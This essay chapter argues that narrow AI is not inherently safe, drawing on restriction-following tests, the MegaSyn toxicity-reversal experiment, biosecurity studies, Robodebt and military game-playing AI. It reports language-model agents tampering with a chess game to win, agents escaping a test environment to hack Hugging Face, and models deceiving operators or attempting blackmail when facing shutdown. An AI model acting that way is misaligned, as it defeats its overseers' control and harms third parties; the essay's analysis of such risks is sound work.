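A model's abilities determine which harms are possible, and the context determines which of them happen and how often. AlphaZero's chess network can't write a phishing email in any context, because it has never learned a language. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a model that cannot be misused to a computer that "can't be used for bad things". The analogy suits a chatbot, which resembles a general-purpose computer. A chess engine is more like a pocket calculator, which isn't hard to make useless for crime.

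### General models in narrow jobs

Many companies give a general-purpose model a single job, such as answering questions from a shop's customers. If AlphaZero is safe because its range of tasks is narrow, limiting the model to one job should make it safer too.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well language models follow such restrictions. They gave each of 20 open-weight models 21 different jobs through written instructions, which listed what the model should help with and what it should refuse. Then they asked factual questions unrelated to the job. On average, the models failed to refuse about 12% of these questions, and about 71% when the researchers reworded them to look relevant to the job.

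Some models refused far more of the disguised off-topic questions than others, but they usually refused more legitimate questions too. In English, the largest Qwen model refused 99% of the plain off-topic questions but only 29% of the disguised ones. One Mistral model refused 76% of the disguised questions, but also about 27% of the legitimate ones. Adding a reminder of the instructions helped considerably but didn't solve the problem.

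The off-topic questions were harmless, so the experiment measures whether a restriction holds, not how much damage follows when it fails. But it does show that giving a system a narrow job doesn't make the system narrow, since a model told to discuss only appointments keeps everything else it has learned. In the example of the firm, an employee who wanted a fraudulent letter could probably get one. The firm's chatbot is fairly safe because it has few users and the employer knows them, and a written instruction makes it only slightly safer.

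A restriction in the surrounding software is much harder to get around. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Snover imagines an app that can only answer "hot dog" or "not hot dog". The software blocks any other output, however capable the model is. Similarly, AlphaZero's program removes illegal moves before choosing a move. Snover adds that mistaking a bratwurst for a hot dog would not put anyone in hospital. These low stakes matter as much as the restriction, since an order to fire or hold fire also has only two options.

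Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, would prefer systems built for narrow tasks. In a 2025 *New York Times* article, which Goforth quotes in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, he argued that developers should stop using general-purpose models for every task because they cannot guarantee that the models will follow safety instructions. Studies had found that some models deceived their operators or attempted blackmail when faced with shutdown. Marcus wrote that specialised systems, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold and Waymo's driving software, won't misbehave in these ways because they operate within much narrower limits.

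This is true of blackmail, but a self-driving car can cause other harms, such as injuring people. That risk also depends on how a company deploys its cars. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety record among its competitors, while Cruise was more aggressive, had worse results and lost its licence. The two companies' software was equally narrow, so narrowness doesn't explain the difference. Caution may explain only part of it, because the software also differed in quality.

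Marcus's *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026) puts more weight on reliability. He calls for a return to classical, deterministic AI, in which the same input always produces the same output, and points out that no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website. Determinism is a doubtful explanation for this. A language model that always picks its most probable token is close to deterministic, but it would still repeat its mistakes. A route planner can't hack a website because it only outputs routes. Marcus also lists recommendation engines among the safe systems, although many people blame those on social media for serious social harm. The evidence for that is disputed, but these engines reach billions of people and select what they read.

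Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI doubt that a general model can have a narrow job if the job involves people. They make this argument in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in response to a suggestion they heard from senior people in AI. The suggestion was to build an extremely persuasive AI and use it only to convince politicians to ban dangerous AI. This AI would only talk, so it would need no robots or laboratory.

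Yudkowsky and Soares answer that "just talking" is not a narrow task. To persuade a wary politician, an AI would have to predict how people react to many different arguments and choose its words accordingly. That takes a detailed understanding of people and the world they talk about, a kind of generality that chess engines never needed. The AI could use the same understanding for other purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare being surprised by this to being surprised that an AI trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

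The part of the argument about abilities is convincing, given how much a language model has to learn to predict text. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and expect such an AI to notice that it could pursue its own goals better outside its operators' control. This depends on whether the AI has goals that its operators' control would hinder, which the example of the cars doesn't address. They are also describing an AI far more persuasive than any human, so their conclusion doesn't transfer directly to a shop's customer service chatbot.

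Marcus and MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares agree that specialised systems are safer, but disagree about what is wrong with general ones. Marcus thinks general systems are too unreliable to trust with internet access, and considers human extinction very unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about systems that are too capable.

They also doubt that narrow systems can replace general ones. Deep Blue's victory at chess did not transform the economy, partly, they think, because the system was so narrow. In their view, people who propose a safe, restricted AI often assume tight restrictions when discussing its dangers but forget them when discussing its benefits. AlphaFold is a partial counterexample, since it is narrow and very useful to biologists. But it can't answer a customer's complaint, and a company that wants to automate that task needs a more general system.

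### Language models at the chessboard

In a 2025 study, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told several language models to win a chess game against the engine Stockfish. Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that the models played Black and could run commands on the computer that hosted the game. Some of them tampered with the game instead of trying to win by playing chess.

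Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* reports how often AI models tried to cheat in hundreds of trials in January and February 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 11%. Only these two did so without a prompt from the researchers, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated only after one. Most attempts failed, and o1-preview won 6% of its games by cheating.

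Critics questioned the researchers' conclusions. The rates apply only to early 2025 models in this one setup, and they do not show that a model wanted to win or resented losing. The researchers had told the models to beat an opponent that no human can beat, and had given them a computer on which tampering was possible. They wrote that AI was not close to taking over military or civilian infrastructure, but worried that companies were deploying it faster than they could make it safe.

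The study is useful here because Stockfish and the language models had the same task. Stockfish could not have tampered with the game, however badly it was losing, because it only outputs moves. Tampering required both general knowledge of how computers work and access to one, and the language models had both. If the researchers had accepted only legal moves from them, the models would have lost without tampering.

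In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for the test (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

*OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model under test was unreleased. It had no public users, so an estimate that counted only public users would have put its expected harm at zero. For agents, U has to include the developer's own staff and automated tests, and S depends on what the agents can reach if the barriers around them fail.

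The usual precaution in computer security is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. A chess engine needs only the position on the board, so removing all other access doesn't affect its play. An agent that books travel needs a payment card and access to websites, and every further restriction makes it less useful.

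## Narrow systems in dangerous fields

Drug companies, hospitals and governments use narrow programs too. If narrowness alone made a chess engine safe, it should also make these programs safe.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the edition before the one by Bengio and colleagues, makes the usual distinction between narrow and general-purpose AI. It covers only general-purpose AI, because this was advancing fastest and researchers understood its risks less well. But it adds that narrow systems in fields such as medicine, advertising and banking "can pose significant risks", including biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations.

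### MegaSyn

In 2020, the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to give a talk on how someone might misuse AI that designs drugs. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company's researchers had spent decades trying to improve health with computers and had never thought about such misuse. They decided to test the possibility on their own program, MegaSyn.

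MegaSyn proposes molecules and gives each one a score, which steers its next proposals. A molecule gains points if other models predict that it will have the desired effect in the body, and loses points if they predict that it will be toxic. The researchers reversed the second rule, so that toxicity earned points. A simplified example with invented numbers shows what this does:

| Molecule | Predicted effect | Predicted toxicity | Normal score | Score after the change |
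|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 8 − 1 = 7 | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 8 − 7 = 1 | 8 + 7 = 15 |

Normally the program would prefer A and drop B. After the change it prefers B and looks for more molecules like it.

The researchers left the program running overnight on a 2015 Mac. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the program proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours. Some were known chemical weapons, although the researchers had not entered their structures. Many others were new, and the models predicted that they would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. The researchers made none of the molecules and did not try to pick out the most promising ones.

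MegaSyn is about as narrow as a chess engine. It outputs only a list of molecules, and can't write a letter or run a program. Like AlphaZero, it searches an enormous number of possibilities for the ones that score highest. Someone could make the same change to AlphaZero's training, so that a loss counts as +1 and a win as −1, and the engine would try to get checkmated. That would be harmless, and reversing the goal is alarming in drug design only because the subject is different.

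### Designing a molecule and making it

The usual objection is that someone still has to turn a design into a weapon. Margaret Kosal, a biosecurity specialist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes it in Hunter (2024), *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*. Producing such a compound takes advanced chemistry, engineering skill and the right materials. Its makers also have to handle it safely, which is difficult with known chemicals and harder with new ones, whose behaviour nobody has studied. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to do in practice what seemed possible in theory. She thought it might be premature to regulate such software before anyone had shown that it made weapons easier to develop.

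The objection is strong. The toxicity figures were only predictions, and the known weapons on the list are weak evidence of how accurate those predictions were for the new molecules. A group with the skill to make a new nerve agent could probably also make an old one, so the list might add very little to the harm the group could do. Elana Fertig, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, replied that a program that produces so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the work. The company's researchers also pointed out that many firms make chemicals to order, with few checks on what they make.

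But if the objection is right, MegaSyn is fairly safe because the molecules are hard to make. If making them became easy, MegaSyn would become much more dangerous without becoming any broader, so the objection doesn't support the idea that narrow systems are harmless.

### More people or worse weapons

Biology has both narrow and general systems, so it allows a more direct comparison. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) distinguishes the risks of language models from those of biological design tools, programs trained on biological data that help design proteins or other biological agents. Language models may enable more people to cause harm, while design tools may increase the worst harm that skilled people can cause.

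| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Without design tools** | Few people can cause harm on a large scale | More people can do what experts can already do |
| **With design tools** | Skilled people can cause worse harm | More people can cause worse harm |

A language model can gather knowledge from many sources, explain it to a beginner and mention things the beginner didn't know to ask about. Sandbrink gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. It failed, perhaps partly because its chief scientist lacked knowledge that a chatbot could now supply. A design tool is little help to a beginner, because the user has to know what to ask for and what to do with the answer. But it might eventually help an expert create a pathogen worse than any found in nature.

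The two effects multiply. If language models doubled the number of people able to carry out an attack, and design tools made the worst attack ten times as deadly, the expected harm would rise twentyfold. Sandbrink also expects the two kinds of system to merge, as chatbots learn to operate design tools for people who couldn't use them alone.

If Sandbrink is right, the more specialised system could do more harm in the worst case, contrary to the argument from narrowness. But Sandbrink called most of these risks speculative in 2023, and the evidence since then is mixed.

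### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that language models help people with biology, but mainly with the parts done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on such tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes novices with access as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the share of correct answers increased about 3.4-fold.

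The effect was much weaker in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which chatbots did not raise the number of novices who completed the core tasks. Novices with chatbots got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that chatbots made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot. However, according to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, researchers have overestimated how much a lack of practical skill still holds novices back.

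Design tools have advanced quickly. Bengio and colleagues describe the first study in which an AI model designed the whole genome of a virus. The virus infects bacteria, not people. According to Chan and colleagues, 16 of the designs worked when researchers built and tested them. Other research suggests that such models succeed only when their designs stay fairly close to existing viruses. By September 2026, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

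The absence of a published case is reassuring, but less so than it would be in another field. Laws, treaties and the danger of spreading harmful information keep researchers from running or publishing the most direct tests, and governments often keep their work secret. The absence therefore doesn't tell us much about what a well-funded state could do.

The evidence partly supports Sandbrink's distinction. Language models have helped beginners with tasks done at a computer, and design tools have produced working viral genomes. But it isn't clear that beginners gain the most from language models. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or people who are already skilled. Nobody has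 publicly linked a biological attack to either kind of system, so neither half of the prediction about actual harm has been confirmed.

### Why a narrow tool can't refuse

Developers can train a chatbot to refuse a dangerous request because the user has to put it into words. These refusals are unreliable, but they stop some people. A design tool receives a sequence or a set of desired properties, which may look the same whether the user wants a vaccine or a weapon. The tool has no model of people or their intentions, so it cannot distinguish the two. Stockfish likewise cannot distinguish a student who is studying a position from a player who is cheating.

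Chan and colleagues note that the methods developers use to make chatbots behave well transfer poorly to biological models. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Another study examined 57 of the most advanced tools and rated about 13 of them (23%) as having high potential for misuse. About eight of those 13 (61.5%) were fully open source. The sample is small, but the study found no sign that developers restricted the more dangerous tools more tightly than the others.

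Narrowness therefore removes one possible safeguard, so most of the protection has to come from others, such as limits on who can use a tool or checks by the companies that make DNA to order. Sandbrink wants governments to make these checks compulsory, because a biological design does no harm until someone physically makes it. According to Hunter, few if any countries required them in 2024. Like a chess tournament's ban on phones, these checks limit what people can do with a program's output without changing the program.

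### Whether biology models are narrow

A defender of narrow AI could reply that the most worrying biology models aren't narrow. The *International AI Safety Report* supports this. Its 2025 edition counts an AI system as general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of sufficiently distinct tasks within a single domain, such as structural biology, and names AlphaFold 3, a later version of the protein-structure program, as an example. Bengio and colleagues kept this rule in 2026, explaining that people can adapt such models to many purposes, including predicting how proteins interact and where a drug molecule will attach.

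This is a sensible way to decide what a report on general-purpose AI should cover. It also shows that the case for narrow AI depends heavily on how "narrow" is defined. Gary Marcus and the Singapore research agenda both use AlphaFold as an example of safe, specialised AI. Anyone who defends narrow AI by classing the dangerous biology models as general-purpose has to class AlphaFold 3 the same way, and then loses the best example of a narrow system that does a great deal of good.

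The new label also doesn't remove every counterexample. Bengio and colleagues say that reversing a toxicity score, as in the MegaSyn experiment, demonstrates similar risks from narrower tools. And a biology model's danger doesn't come from its breadth within a domain. A program that mastered every board game would perform hundreds of distinct tasks in one domain and be about as safe as AlphaZero.

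### Robodebt

The harms from MegaSyn and the design tools are only possible ones, but Australia's Robodebt scheme, a very simple narrow system, caused actual harm without a malicious user. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated calculation to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

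This works for someone with a steady wage. Suppose instead that a woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13. She has earned A$26,000 in the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified benefit rule, she gets A$550 a fortnight when she has no income, and loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. The calculation assumes that she earned A$1,000 while unemployed and should have received only

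550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$150

The government would then claim back A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total, from someone who owed nothing.

Officials had long used averaging to flag possible errors, which staff then investigated. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips several years old. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

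In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of some A$4,100 each, and had collected about A$751 million of it. Two mothers told a royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In its 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

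Many people wouldn't call Robodebt AI, because it consisted of a division and a comparison and learned nothing from data. That makes it a better test of the argument from narrowness. It was far narrower than AlphaZero, any programmer could have easily understood it, and it worked as its designers intended, yet it did more documented harm than all chess engines combined.

### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

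From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to give applications for childcare benefit a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's data protection authority found this discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

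Parents who made small paperwork mistakes often had to repay a whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and in January 2021 it resigned over the affair.

The model was only one cause. Investigators also singled out families without using it, and the ruinous repayments resulted from a harsh reading of the law. A score alone did not require anyone to repay money, but it influenced whom officials suspected, and parents had no practical way to find out why they had been chosen.

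People made the important decisions in both countries, just as people decide to cheat at chess. Narrow programs let them apply bad decisions to far more people than they could have handled by hand, and made the results look like neutral calculations.

### The reply that the claim was only about games

| System | What it can do | What depends on the output | What turns the output into harm |
|---|---|---|---|
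| Chess engine | Choose chess moves | Usually one game | A player copies the move |
| MegaSyn | Propose molecules | Possibly many lives | Someone makes the molecule, which is hard |
| Dutch risk model | Score benefit applications | A family's income | Officials act on the score |
| Robodebt | Compare two income figures | A person's income | The government demands the money |

All four systems are narrow, but their risks are very different, mostly because of the field in which people use them and how easily an output leads to action. MegaSyn has the highest stakes but has done no known harm, because making the molecules is hard. Robodebt had lower stakes for each person, but its calculations led directly to demands for money.

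Someone who thinks AlphaZero is harmless could fairly object that none of this is relevant, because the original claim was about a program that plays board games, not one that designs molecules or collects debts. Robodebt doesn't make Stockfish any more dangerous, and apart from cheating and its effects on the people who play, a chess move can do little harm.

But if the claim holds only for games, then the engine is safe because it plays games, not for the usual reason that it can do only one thing. Some writers apply the claim to narrow AI in general, as the survey of middle-power jurisdictions does for weapons, and MegaSyn is a direct counterexample to that version.

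The claim about games also covers only trained engines. If a company used a similar method to train a network that proposes molecules, the method's origin in games wouldn't make that network any safer.

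## Military uses of game-playing methods

A chess engine can't fly a drone, but people who build drones can read the papers that explain how chess engines learn. The training method is therefore dual use, meaning that it can serve both harmless and harmful ends. An armed force can use the method to train a new program for a different task, whereas a cheat misuses a finished program that still only plays its game.

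### Pluribus and Strategy Robot

Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University and Noam Brown of Facebook built Pluribus to play Texas hold'em against five opponents at once. Like AlphaZero, it learned from self-play without any human games. But poker requires a different kind of strategy because players can't see each other's cards. Unlike a strong chess move, a bluff stops working if a player uses it too often, so a poker program has to learn how often to take each action.

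Pluribus learned these frequencies through regret minimisation. After each practice hand, the algorithm goes back over one player's decisions and works out what the alternatives would have earned. It can do this because all six players are copies of the same program, so it can calculate how the others would have responded. The regret of an action a is the difference between what a would have earned and what the current strategy earned on average, added up over all hands t:

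R(a) = Σ_t (v_t(a) − v_t)

In the standard version of the method, the next strategy takes actions in proportion to their regret and drops those with negative regret:

p(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ_b max(R(b), 0)

Suppose a player starts by choosing each of three actions a third of the time. With the invented payoffs below, the average is 10 chips.

| Action | Chips it would have earned | Regret | New probability |
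|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | −60 | −70 | 0% |
| Call | 30 | 20 | 29% |
| Raise | 60 | 50 | 71% |

The other copies also learn. If one copy raises too often with weak cards, the others start to call, so raising pays less and its regret falls.

Storing a regret for every possible decision would take more bytes than there are atoms in the universe, according to Facebook AI (2019). Pluribus therefore groups similar situations and treats them alike, which gives it a rough plan for the whole game. During play, it refines this plan by searching a few moves ahead. AlphaZero gives each position where its search stops a single value, while Pluribus assumes that every player could continue in four ways, by following the rough plan or by leaning toward folding, calling or raising. This steers it away from plans that work against only one kind of opponent. Pluribus also has no neural network, and its training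 would have cost less than $150 at cloud computing prices.

Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker against thirteen professionals, five at a time, each of whom had won more than $1 million. It won about 5 big blinds (compulsory bets of 100 chips) per 100 hands, or about five chips a hand. At a dollar a chip, it would have made roughly $1,000 an hour. Even top professionals can lose over 10,000 hands through bad luck, so the researchers subtracted an estimate of card luck. After this correction, a program with no real advantage would have done this well about 2% of the time.

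In another test, three professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. They lost 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5 big blinds per 100 hands, with standard errors of 2.2, 2.0 and 1.0. None of these losses is conclusive alone, but their average of 2.3 is slightly more than two standard errors above zero.

Brown told Business Insider that the team withheld the code partly because of its potential impact on the poker community. But the team described the method in the journal *Science*, so withholding the code mainly stopped people who couldn't rebuild the program themselves, which probably included most would-be cheats but not defence contractors.

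In early 2018, before Pluribus, Sandholm founded Strategy Robot to adapt his laboratory's game-playing technology for government uses such as war games and planning. Simonite (2019) reports in *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes to Work for the Pentagon* that the company received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million in August 2018. The contract supported the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon agency that brings in commercial technology. The contract shows that the Army wanted the technology, but not that the technology improved any military plan.

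Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) explains how the partners divided the rights. Strategy Robot holds an exclusive licence to use the laboratory's technology for defence and intelligence, and Pluribus incorporates large parts of that technology. The partners promised only that the poker-specific code they wrote together would not be used for defence. According to Sandholm, that code was useless for anything except poker, so the partners gave up very little by making the promise.

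The mathematics used to play poker can also be applied to military planning and medicine. Brown told Quartz that Pluribus is, "at the end of the day," a poker bot, but he also called its techniques very general. Sandholm had listed war gaming and military planning among the possible uses of its predecessor, Libratus. His own grant from the Army Research Office, however, was for using game theory to steer the evolution of organisms and so fight disease.

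### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) announced a programme to automate air combat and cited AI's victories in chess, Go and poker. DARPA started with dogfights, or close-range fights between aircraft, because they have a clear objective, a measurable outcome and known physical limits. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) write in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that the preliminary competition of that name was meant to test whether AI could learn basic fighter manoeuvres.

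In August 2020 a program by Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, beat programs from seven other teams in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, then won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes the programme's manager, who praised the result but called the simulation a "limited environment". One limitation was that Heron's program had perfect information about both aircraft, an advantage that Aviation Today (2020) notes never exists in real combat.

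The "Alpha" in the competition's name doesn't mean the programs descended from AlphaZero. Heron told Janes that it won because it used reinforcement learning for everything from aircraft control to tactics, but reinforcement learning is decades older than AlphaZero and includes many other algorithms.

More detail is available about Lockheed Martin's program, which came second and also beat a human pilot 5–0. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe three neural networks that each learned a different way of flying, and a fourth that chose among them. All of them learned with an algorithm called soft actor-critic, which looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total of

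r + α × H

Here r is the reward at each moment, H measures how varied the program's choice of actions is, and α sets how much that variety counts. The bonus for variety keeps the program from settling too early on one way of flying.

Lockheed's program did not use tree search. In its original form, AlphaZero's search picks from a list of separate moves, whereas Lockheed's program adjusted the aircraft's rudder, throttle and other controls 50 times a second over a continuous range. AlphaZero also needs no reward except the result of the game. An untrained program almost never gets into position to hit another aircraft, so Lockheed's engineers used expert knowledge to add rewards for useful intermediate steps.

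The simulated weapons were also simple. Neither aircraft fired anything. A program did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a rate that depended on the distance d in feet:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500, for d between 500 and 3,000

The rate was therefore 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. A fight lasted five minutes at most.

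In December 2022 DARPA and the Air Force began testing the programme's software in a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. By September 2023 the teams had flown 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of software. That month the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights. The Air Force did not announce who won. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the aircraft while software flew it.

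The flights used machine learning, but neither they nor the trials show that the software was derived from AlphaZero. The flights do show that a program trained largely in simulation can control a fighter safely under supervision. DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, aims to develop AI for combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. This kind of combat is harder to simulate because each side depends on uncertain sensor readings.

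### MuZero aboard a spy plane

One military experiment used MuZero, AlphaZero's direct successor. On 14 December 2020, a US Air Force program called ARTUμ controlled the radar of a U-2 spy plane during a training flight while a human flew the aircraft. The Air Force said in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2020) that it had modified MuZero's "gaming algorithms" for the purpose. MuZero searches ahead as AlphaZero does, but it doesn't need the rules in advance because it learns to predict the results of its actions.

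The Air Force turned control of a U-2's radar into a game for a computer program. *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots* (Kahn, 2020) reports that the program gained points for finding enemy targets and lost points if the simulated U-2 was shot down. On the flight, the program decided whether to use the radar to hunt for missiles or to protect the aircraft, and the pilot could not override it.

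DeepMind told Kahn that it had no part in the project, had not licensed any technology for it and had learned of it from the press. The company had also signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. But it had published MuZero's algorithm, and the pledge bound only those who signed it. DeepMind had kept AlphaZero's trained networks private, but this would not have prevented the project because the Air Force needed only the method.

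Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, warned that it was a small step from this test to software that directs lethal action. The flight was an exercise and ARTUμ fired nothing, but the radar was helping to select targets for a simulated missile strike. To use the program for lethal action, the military would have had to decide to connect it to weapons, but would not have had to change the method much.

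### Stratego and wargaming

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, while a Texas hold'em player can have only 1,326 hands. The poker program Pluribus calculates how it would act with every hand it might hold, but no computer could do that for every arrangement in Stratego.

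*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced DeepMind's DeepNash, which ranked in the top three on an online platform but later lost to most of the leading players it met. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ataraxos, a much stronger and cheaper program, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

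Ataraxos has one network that proposes moves and predicts results, much like AlphaZero's, and another that estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Before each move, the program samples likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out continuations up to 40 moves deep and compares the average results. It then shifts its move probabilities moderately toward the better moves. When the researchers removed the main limit on this shift, the program played far worse than it did without search, because it relied too heavily on how it would have played in its opponent's place.

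Training Ataraxos took about 163 million games and cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash needed 5.5 billion games and between $3 million and $4.5 million. A university group or a small company can afford the lower price, and the code for Ataraxos is public. The US Office of Naval Research funded part of the research. The office funds a lot of basic science, so its support is weak evidence of a planned weapon, but the paper names military conflict as a setting with hidden information.

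Besides Ataraxos, other programs have beaten top human players at games with hidden information. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) reports a 16–4 victory over the top-ranked player of Fog of War chess, in which players can't see most of the opponent's pieces. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for an online strategy game that was trained in seven days on four graphics chips. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18.

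| Program | Task | Method | Relation to AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus | Poker | Self-play with regret minimisation, and search | Separate line of research |
| Lockheed Martin's program | Simulated dogfights | Soft actor-critic | Separate line of research |
| ARTUμ | A U-2's radar | MuZero | Direct descendant |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | Self-play reinforcement learning, and search | Same general design, different algorithms |

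Armed forces have long used wargames, in which officers play out a conflict to test their plans, and the Pentagon is now spending heavily on software for them. In August 2026 the software company Code Metal won an $80 million Pentagon contract to modernize wargaming (Fore, 2026, *Code Metal lands $80 million Pentagon deal to modernize military wargaming*). Under an earlier project, Thunderforge, Scale AI is bringing AI agents into military planning and operations, according to The Washington Times (2025).

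Neither contract shows that the Pentagon uses a descendant of AlphaZero to plan wars. Thunderforge's agents rely on language models, which, unlike Stratego programs, can read reports and write plans. But a wargame that runs quickly on modern computers could also be used to train programs through self-play.

### What self-play needs and war lacks

Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to work for strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed", which is a demanding condition. Self-play needs a simulator to generate experience, a score to rank outcomes, and rules that stay the same after training, all of which chess has.

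| | Chess | Simulated dogfight | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Exact and very fast | Accurate flight, unrealistically perfect sensors | Rough, and hard to check against reality |
| Score | Win, draw or loss | Damage done within five minutes | Disputed, even afterwards |
| Rules | Complete and fixed | Known physics, simplified weapons | The enemy can change tactics and weapons |

Without a simulator, a program has no realistic way to get enough practice. Ataraxos's 163 million training games would have taken about 1,550 years if they had been real five-minute dogfights flown one after another.

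Small errors in a simulator can matter more than they appear to, because training tends to exploit them. Suppose an enemy radar can detect an aircraft at 110 kilometres, but the simulator puts the limit at 100. A program rewarded for getting close will learn to fly at 101 kilometres, where the real radar can detect it. A cautious pilot who kept 130 kilometres away would remain undetected despite the error. This problem can't arise in chess, because the simulated game is identical to the real one.

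The score causes a different problem, because someone has to decide how many points each outcome is worth. Suppose a radar program like ARTUμ gets 1 point for finding a missile launcher and loses 5 points if the aircraft is shot down. To find one more launcher, it will accept an increase of up to 20 percentage points in the chance of losing the aircraft. If the penalty is 50 points instead, it will accept an increase of only 2 percentage points. If the score leaves out civilians, the program won't learn to avoid them. It would also be hard to put a number on the risk that an attack starts a larger war.

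Unlike most board games, a war can also involve more than two sides, and both sides can end up worse off than if they had not fought. In a game with two sides, where one side's gain is the other's loss, there is a strategy that can't lose on average whatever the opponent does. Facebook AI points out that this guarantee disappears with three or more players. Pluribus won at six-player poker without it, but poker players have little chance to communicate or form alliances, while countries do both.

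Game-playing methods may have a substantial military future, because many military tasks are much more like games than war as a whole is. Dogfighting, intercepting missiles and scheduling radars all have fairly clear goals and well-understood physics. These tasks also happen fast, which gives armed forces a reason to automate them. DARPA wants software to handle split-second manoeuvres while pilots direct the wider battle. Game-playing methods are therefore more likely to enter war through such tasks than through a program that plans whole campaigns.

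### The attacks on KataGo

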